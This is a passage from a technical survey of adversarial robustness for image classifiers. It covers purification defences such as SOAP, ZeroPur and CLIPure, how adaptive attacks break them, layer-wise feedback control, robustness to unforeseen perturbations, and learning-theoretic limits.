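The second row shows that training on both tasks helps little without the correction. The high figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because an attack that minimizes the change to an image stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any movement back towards natural images restores the right answer. On CIFAR-100, correction with the consistency task also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 74.0% to 61.0%.

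Shi and colleagues also designed an attack that raises the classification loss while keeping the second task's loss low:

$$\max_{x_a}\; L_{\text{cls}}(x_a) - \beta\,L_{\text{aux}}(x_a).$$

An image with a low auxiliary loss should need little correction. The attack in the SOAP paper did not lower accuracy, and the paper concluded that knowing the defence gives an attacker no easy advantage. But the attack evaluates both losses on the image *before* correction. A more direct attack would maximise $L_{\text{cls}}(x_a + \delta(x_a))$, which takes account of how the correction responds to the attack. The sign function in $\delta$ has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary code would treat $\delta$ as a constant, and the attacker would need to replace the sign with a smooth function. Dou and colleagues' attack on their masked autoencoder was similar to SOAP's and much weaker than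 ordinary PGD, so the failure of this approach in both cases is little evidence of robustness.

ZeroPur needs no second task and no extra training, only the embeddings that the classifier already computes. It blurs the attacked image and then changes the original so that its embedding moves towards that of the blurred copy. A second stage pushes the embedding further in the same direction. If $h(x_a)$ is the attacked embedding and $h(x_s)$ is the embedding after the first stage, the second stage looks for an image $x$ that makes

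$$\big(h(x) - h(x_a)\big)^\top \big(h(x_s) - h(x_a)\big)$$

large. The blurred image need not be good enough to classify, because it only has to supply a direction. This works if blurring moves the embedding towards the right class, as it often does for a perturbation made of fine detail. An attacker who knows the method can choose a perturbation that survives blurring, and the second stage may then strengthen the error. Such perturbations are not hard to find, since Wang and colleagues' transferred attack defeated a simple blur on nearly every image.

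### Purifying a pre-trained embedding

A purifier can change an image's embedding instead of the image itself. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) does this with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give each image an embedding similar to that of its caption. CLIP can classify images without training on the particular classes (zero-shot classification). It compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity.

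CLIPure moves the image's embedding towards regions where clean embeddings are more likely. One version estimates this likelihood with a diffusion model of CLIP embeddings, taken from the image generator DALL-E 2. The other uses the cosine similarity between the embedding and that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a." The second version needs no generative model and is two to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier purifiers. In its simplest form, the update for an embedding $u$ of length one is

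$$u \leftarrow \frac{u + \eta\,\nabla_u \log p(u)}{\|u + \eta\,\nabla_u \log p(u)\|_2}.$$

The division keeps the length at one. Zhang and colleagues found this necessary because differences in length could make purification fail.

Their case for using embeddings starts from a measure of purification risk, the divergence between the attack process and the purification process. They derive a lower bound for it:

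$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla \log p(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2^2\right]\sigma^2\Delta t \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the random part of the attack and $\Delta t$ is a short time step. The bound is lower when the likelihood is smooth and when attacked inputs are easy to tell from clean ones. On 512 ImageNet images, the measured divergence between clean and attacked inputs was several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space. But because this is a lower bound on the risk, reducing it does not show that the risk is small. The attacks in this comparison targeted CLIP without the purifier, and an attacker who knows the likelihood can look for embeddings that score as clean.

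Reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 71.7% and 59.6% for the best earlier results listed. Across 13 other datasets, average robust accuracy at 4/255 was 108% higher in relative terms than an adversarially trained CLIP's. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly above Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of 90.46% for people, though the attacked images were different.

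The geometry of the cosine version gives a reason for doubt. Let $t_0$ be the embedding of the unfinished phrase. The gradient of the cosine similarity at $u$ is $t_0 - (u^\top t_0)\,u$, so each step only rescales $u$ and adds a multiple of $t_0$. After any number of steps, the result has the form $u' = au + bt_0$. If $t_c$ and $t_k$ are the text embeddings of two classes, the lead of class $c$ over class $k$ is

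$$(t_c - t_k)^\top u' = a\,(t_c - t_k)^\top u + b\,(t_c - t_k)^\top t_0.$$

The second term favours the same class for every image. It is zero if the unfinished phrase is equally similar to both classes. Since $a$ is positive for small steps, purification then cannot change which of the two classes scores higher. The update seems unable to recover what the attack removed.

An independent test supports this doubt. *TARO* corrected the attack's gradients and reduced an embedding-space purifier's accuracy from a reported 91.1% to 0.0%. The purifier was probably CLIPure, which has the same reported accuracy. The geometric argument does not cover the version with a diffusion model, whose gradient can depend on the embedding in more complicated ways.

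Defense-GAN searches a generator's latent space, which limits the result more tightly because the output can contain only what the generator can produce. Shi and colleagues report that Defense-GAN kept 91.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, compared with 84.9% for SOAP, but does not work on CIFAR-10. Their PGD attack targeted only the classification loss. An attacker can also choose a perturbation that leads the search to a code for the wrong class, and a stronger generator did not prevent this in Nie and colleagues' test on faces.

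### Feedback control between layers

A correction at the input or the output misses the chance to stop noise while it is growing. Feedback control corrects the activations at every layer. It treats the layers as time steps of a moving system, in which the activations $h_t$ are the state, and adds a control $u_t$ before each layer $F_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = F_t(h_t + u_t).$$

The designer first records the activations of clean images and learns the surface, or manifold, on which they lie. The simplest model is a flat subspace from principal component analysis. If the columns of $V_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, and the activations have mean zero, then $Q_t = I - V_tV_t^\top$ picks out the part of a state that lies off the subspace. The control problem is

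$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\|Q_t(h_t + u_t)\|_2^2 + c\,\|u_t\|_2^2\right].$$

The first term pulls each state towards the clean subspace, and the second keeps the controls small so that they damage clean images less. Each control affects all later states, so an exact solution needs repeated forward and backward passes through the network. The problem uses no label and no model of the attack, so it suits a defender who does not know the attack.

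Solving one layer at a time gives a simple formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u_t = -\frac{1}{1+c}\,Q_t h_t,$$

which leaves a share $\alpha = c/(1+c)$ of the part outside the subspace. With $c = 0.25$, one correction leaves 20% of it. Now assume that every layer is linear and preserves lengths, that clean activations lie exactly in the learned subspaces, and that each layer maps its clean subspace into the next one and the perpendicular directions into perpendicular ones. If the perturbation consists of a part $e_\parallel$ inside the first subspace and a part $e_\perp$ outside it, the squared error after $T$ layers is

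$$\|e_\parallel\|_2^2 + \alpha^{2T}\,\|e_\perp\|_2^2.$$

After three layers, less than 1% of the length of $e_\perp$ remains, but $e_\parallel$ is unchanged. If the layers can stretch distances, a bound must also include their stretch factors, which can make it too loose to be useful in a deep network. Real layers are also not linear, and clean activations only approximately fill a subspace.

This should work well against an attacker who ignores the control, since Panda and Roy found that ordinary attacks mostly change activations along directions in which natural images vary little. An attacker who knows the subspaces can differentiate through the formula above, which is just a matrix multiplication, and look for a perturbation that moves the activations within them. A smaller subspace restricts such attacks more but also removes more detail from clean activations. Variation that looks like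 noise may still help the classifier. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that methods which switch off disrupted activations lose useful evidence about the class, and cites Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn from non-robust features.

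## Robustness to perturbations that nobody specified

A designer can test a defence only against a finite list of attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to choose from that list. A defence against one kind of noise also gives some protection against others. For attacks bounded by a norm, the amount of protection depends partly on how much the perturbation sets overlap.

### How the norm balls overlap

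For an input with $d$ values, every perturbation satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

On CIFAR-10, the set of $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to 8/255 and the set of $\ell_2$ perturbations up to the common budget of 0.5 do not contain each other. An image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm can be up to 55 times its $\ell_\infty$ norm. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, well over the budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that $\ell_2$ budget can change a single value by 0.5, which is sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

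The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations still overlap considerably. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.5 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit if the attacker spreads it evenly over at least 8% of the values, or about 254 of them. A random perturbation of that length exceeds the limit in fewer than two values on average. Training within the $\ell_\infty$ limit therefore covers many $\ell_2$ perturbations, but not those that make large changes to a few values.

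Overlap alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier is to the second norm. Suppose a linear classifier has a lead of $M$ over the rival class, and let $w$ be the gradient of that lead. The smallest perturbation that removes the lead has size $r_\infty = M/\|w\|_1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $r_2 = M/\|w\|_2$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, so

$$r_2 = r_\infty\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The ratio on the right is 55 if all 3,072 weights have the same size, and 1 if only one weight is nonzero. A classifier that withstands perturbations of up to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, but no larger, may therefore have an $\ell_2$ limit anywhere from 0.03 to 1.74.

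Strong $\ell_\infty$ training can worsen this ratio. In a linear model the attack lowers the lead by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so training penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Statisticians use the same penalty to make most weights zero. An $\ell_2$ attacker would exploit the few large weights that remain.

Some harmless changes to an image don't fit inside any useful ball. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by 1. An $\ell_\infty$ ball large enough to include that shift contains every possible image.

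### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues measured how well adversarial training protects against attacks not used in training in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and scored each one against each attack. The score is the network's accuracy over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the accuracy that training on that attack achieves. The last column averages the scores for six attacks: $\ell_1$ noise, warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise.

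| Training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | $\ell_2$ score | Average of six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the $\ell_\infty$ score but lowered the average for the other attacks by a quarter and the $\ell_2$ score by 43%. Clean accuracy fell by only 16%, so a general loss of accuracy explains only part of these drops. The linear model predicts a drop for $\ell_2$ attacks, though the drop in deep networks may have other causes. Testing only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have favored the larger budget despite the losses elsewhere.

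Training on both norms at once took twice the computation of $\ell_2$ training and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random ordinary alterations of each training image, raised a standard ResNet-50's average from 13.2 to 23.2. It used no attacks in training and had little effect on clean accuracy.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded the paper under the same title. They provide nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack turns an image $x$ and a set of adjustable numbers $\delta$ into an altered image $A(x, \delta)$. One overlays rings like those in wood, and another overlays coloured polygons. PGD searches for the most harmful $\delta$ within a budget. The main benchmark, ImageNet-UA, averages accuracy over eight of these attacks, which defenders may not train on. The benchmark uses them at strengths that leave the images recognisable to people.

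| Network | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | JPEG | Polygons | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, $\ell_\infty$ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
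| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 13.9% | 0.3% |

The ordinary ConvNeXt has no robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, yet its average is almost twice that of the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50. The ConvNeXt is much larger and was trained on more images, so the comparison shows only that $\ell_\infty$ accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy under other perturbations. The two strongest networks have similar averages but very different weaknesses. Adversarial training protected the ViT-base against fine changes to JPEG coefficients but did little against polygons, while DINOv2 has the opposite pattern.

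Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but its entire advantage over $\ell_\infty$ training in the table comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the two ResNet-50 averages are 10.2% and 10.4%. $\ell_2$ training may do better against the JPEG attack because JPEG compression describes each small block of pixels by its frequencies, and this transformation roughly preserves $\ell_2$ lengths but not $\ell_\infty$ ones. A small $\ell_2$ change in frequencies is therefore still a small $\ell_2$ change in pixels.

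The average also overstates every network's robustness to an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks. Such an attacker would leave at most the accuracy in the last column, where the highest figure is 14.2%.

### Which networks carry robustness over

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the largest study of how design choices affect robustness to unseen noise. The researchers adapted each of 40 pretrained networks to six small image collections with two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES. They trained with each loss in three ways: 50 passes over the data with all weights trainable, five passes with all weights trainable, and 50 passes with only the output layer trainable. They ran five accuracy tests on each of the 1,440 resulting classifiers, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

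All training used $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 4/255. The five tests used clean images, $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\ell_2$ attacks, $\ell_1$ attacks, and common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression. Only the last three measure transfer to a new kind of perturbation, and some $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations also fall within the $\ell_\infty$ training limit. On images of this size, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 2 does so if the attacker spreads it evenly across 11% of the values. An $\ell_1$ perturbation with the full budget of 75 needs to be spread across only 3%.

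The study sums each network's 30 accuracies, one for each test on each collection. The averages below are those sums divided by 30, all for 50 training passes with every weight trainable.

| Network | Pre-training | TRADES | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base (convolution) | ImageNet-22k | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Captioned images (LAION-2B) | 64.7% | 51.4% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 56.7% | 50.4% |
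| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet, adversarial | 55.4% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet | 54.7% | 48.0% |
| CoAtNet-2 (hybrid) | ImageNet-12k | 62.9% | 45.5% |
| Swin-base (attention) | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 60.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-base (attention) | ImageNet-22k | 30.7% | 29.1% |

A convolutional network was best on all six collections, and the researchers conclude that convolution generalises better than attention to new perturbations. This holds for the plain ViT, whose average is less than half of ConvNeXt's after the same pre-training. But Swin, which uses attention within small windows, beat ConvNeXt under both losses when each network had trained first on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet with more classes) and then on ImageNet. The difference may depend less on attention than on whether a network processes an image in local regions.

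For ConvNeXt-base under TRADES, adversarial pre-training on ImageNet gained less than one point over ordinary pre-training on the same images, while ordinary pre-training on the larger ImageNet-22k gained 11 points. Adversarial pre-training helped more when there was little further training. It produced the three top-ranked classifiers both after five training passes and when only the output layer was trained, although the best averages in these settings were only about 26% and 30%, respectively.

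TRADES gave a higher average than adversarial training for 34 of the 40 networks, with an overall mean of 42% compared with 34%. The study also reports that switching losses between adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning helps. However, all the adversarially pretrained networks had used standard adversarial training, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which did better anyway.

Some of TRADES's advantage may come from how it was tested. The researchers gave its penalty a weight of 1, the setting at which Li, Liang and colleagues found gradient masking in every run on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack should expose much of this masking. But the appendix describes cycling through the attacks from one image to the next, so each image apparently faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. That would overstate robust accuracy, especially for networks that mask gradients.

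Networks that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. Clean accuracy was most closely related to accuracy on common corruptions and least closely to accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks. These correlations compare networks with one another, so they do not show how much $\ell_1$ robustness the $\ell_\infty$ training added. The networks had at most about 90 million parameters and the datasets had between 1,020 and 6,922 training images, so the rankings may not apply to larger models or datasets.

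### Training on a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover imperceptible changes of every kind with one perturbation set. They measure the distance between two images by the activations they produce in a convolutional network. At each location in a layer, they scale the activations to length one across the channels, then adjust for the layer's size and join all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance, called LPIPS, is

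$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

In a study with human judges, this distance agreed well with how visible people found seven types of adversarial perturbation.

For a small perturbation, $\phi$ changes by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is its Jacobian. The perturbation set is therefore roughly $\|J\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, which allows large changes in directions that barely affect the activations. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss, the best small step is proportional to

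$$(J^\top J)^{-1} g.$$

With the stretch factors of 10 and 0.5 from the earlier examples, this formula gives a weak direction 400 times the weight of a strong one. Computing the inverse takes a lot of computation, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step. Their strongest attack skips this step and maximises the classification loss minus a penalty for exceeding the allowed distance. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of that attack.

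This method resembles latent adversarial training, since both limit how far activations can move. But here the search changes the image, so it only reaches activations that some image can produce. Scaling the activations to length one prevents a network from changing the distance by making all of a layer's activations larger or smaller. If the network being trained also measures the distance, it could still weaken the attack by becoming more sensitive to harmless changes, which would shrink the set of images the attack may use. Measuring the distance with a separate, fixed network avoids this. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both approaches.

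They tested networks on the 100-class ImageNet subset against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks, and counted an image as safe only if all five failed. Accuracy by this measure was 32.5% with perceptual training, which had used none of the five attacks, compared with 12.3% with $\ell_2$ training and 0.5% with $\ell_\infty$ training.

In Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the perceptually trained network also had the highest worst-case accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, but each of the others was more accurate against the attack it had been trained on.

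The approach still doesn't protect against many imperceptible changes. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy on the ImageNet subset. A perceptual limit also excludes visible changes that don't affect the true label, such as a sticker on a road sign.

### One network for a range of budgets

Even when the norm is known, the budget may not be. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Each was usually the most accurate at its own budget. They then tried to replace all five with one network that takes the budget as a second input. A small extra network turns $\epsilon$ into a scale and a shift for each channel, and changes the activations $F(x)$ to

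$$(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)) \odot F(x) + B(\epsilon),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Training draws a budget at random, attacks within it and gives the network that budget. The addition increases the number of parameters by 4.6%.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
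| Random budgets, no second input | 87.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% | not given |
| Second input always 8/255 | 87.4% | 69.8% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| Second input equal to the true budget | 93.9% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 25.3% |

The last row gives Hou and Liu's headline result, but it requires the defender to know the attack's budget. If the second input is 0 and the attack uses 8/255, accuracy under PGD falls to 11.7%. A defender who doesn't know the budget could always enter 8/255, which beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD at every budget tested.

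AutoAttack reverses the result at 8/255. The conditional network's accuracy is 20 points lower than under PGD, while the ordinary network's is 12 points lower, so PGD evidently missed more adversarial examples for the conditional network. With a WideResNet-28-10, the conditional network is 24.5% accurate under AutoAttack and the ordinary one 37.5%. These results contradict Hou and Liu's statement that their method matches or surpasses the best fixed-budget network under every attack. The ordinary ResNet-18 is also a weak baseline, since Wang, Mo and colleagues' version was 44.4% accurate under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs and don't mention early stopping, so robust overfitting may have lowered their figures.

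Hou and Liu also tested their method on a news classifier, under an attack that replaces words. When the attack was allowed the most replacements, the classifier kept 19.8% accuracy, compared with 23.3% for the best network trained at one fixed threat level. They acknowledge that their method needs the threat level as an input, and leave estimating it to future work.

### Learning without a description of the attack

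No classifier can resist every change. Let $U(x)$ be the set of inputs that an attacker can make from $x$. If the attacker can turn both a cat photograph and a dog photograph into the same image $z$, the classifier's answer for $z$ must be wrong for at least one of them. Perfect robustness therefore requires that $U(x)$ and $U(x')$ share no inputs whenever $x$ and $x'$ have different true labels. If 20% of the test images form separate pairs that break this rule, robust accuracy can't exceed 90%.

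A classifier can't resist even small changes to every possible image and still tell classes apart. A cat photograph can fade into a dog photograph through a series of images, each within $\epsilon$ of the next. A classifier whose answer never changes within $\epsilon$ of any image would label the whole series "cat". A defender can therefore require stability only around natural images, and only against changes too small to turn one class into another. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a limit of 8/255 is already too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

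Even if the sets of perturbed inputs for each class don't overlap, clean examples aren't enough to identify them. Suppose one class lies at 0 on a line and the other at 1. The attacker can either move points from 0 up as far as 0.6 or move points from 1 down as far as 0.4, but not both. An input at 0.5 belongs to the first class in one case and the second class in the other. The clean data are the same in both cases, so no learner can determine the correct label from them.

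The defender therefore needs some access to the attacker, or an assumption that takes its place. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied what kinds of access are enough. The most useful is a perfect attack oracle, which receives a classifier and a labelled example and returns a successful perturbation whenever one exists. A simple version of the argument uses a finite list of $N$ candidate classifiers, at least one of which withstands every allowed attack:

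1. Predict by a majority vote of the remaining candidates.
2. Give the oracle this vote and a new labelled example to attack.
3. If the attack succeeds, remove every candidate that gives the wrong label for the perturbed input.

A successful attack means the majority was wrong, so it removes at least half of the candidates, but it never removes the fully robust one. With a million candidates, at most 19 attacks can succeed. If the vote withstands attacks on 600 new examples in a row, its robust error is below 1% with 95% confidence. 12,000 examples are always enough for the defender to reach such a run without a description of $U$.

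For infinite families of classifiers, the Littlestone dimension replaces $\log_2 N$. It is the number of mistakes the best learner of this kind makes in the worst case. For linear classifiers with real-valued inputs it is infinite, so the argument needs a further assumption, such as a minimum margin between the classes.

Real attacks such as PGD can miss errors that a perfect oracle would find. The same count still limits how often such an attack can succeed, provided the defender learns the true label after each success. But a long run of failures shows only that this attack rarely succeeds, and a different one may still find errors. The argument also assumes that one candidate classifier is fully robust, and nobody has found such a classifier for ordinary photographs.

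*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes no perturbation set. Test inputs can be anything, including inputs chosen by an attacker who knows the algorithm, but the classifier may abstain. The algorithm receives labelled training examples and the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. It fits a classifier $h$ to the training examples, then searches the same family for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees on many test inputs. It abstains on those inputs and repeats the search until no such $c$ remains.

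This works if the true labelling rule is in the family. If $h$ were wrong on many accepted test inputs, the true rule would be such a $c$, and the search would have found it. The algorithm also rarely rejects normal inputs, because a classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training examples will probably agree with it on similar ones. With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, both the share of wrong answers and the share of normal inputs rejected shrink roughly as $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is.

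The guarantee does not limit how many attacked inputs the algorithm rejects. The algorithm may abstain on every slightly altered cat photograph, even though a person would recognise the cat, so an attacker who only wants to prevent an answer can still succeed. The bound is also of little use for deep networks, whose VC dimension is usually far larger than the number of training images.
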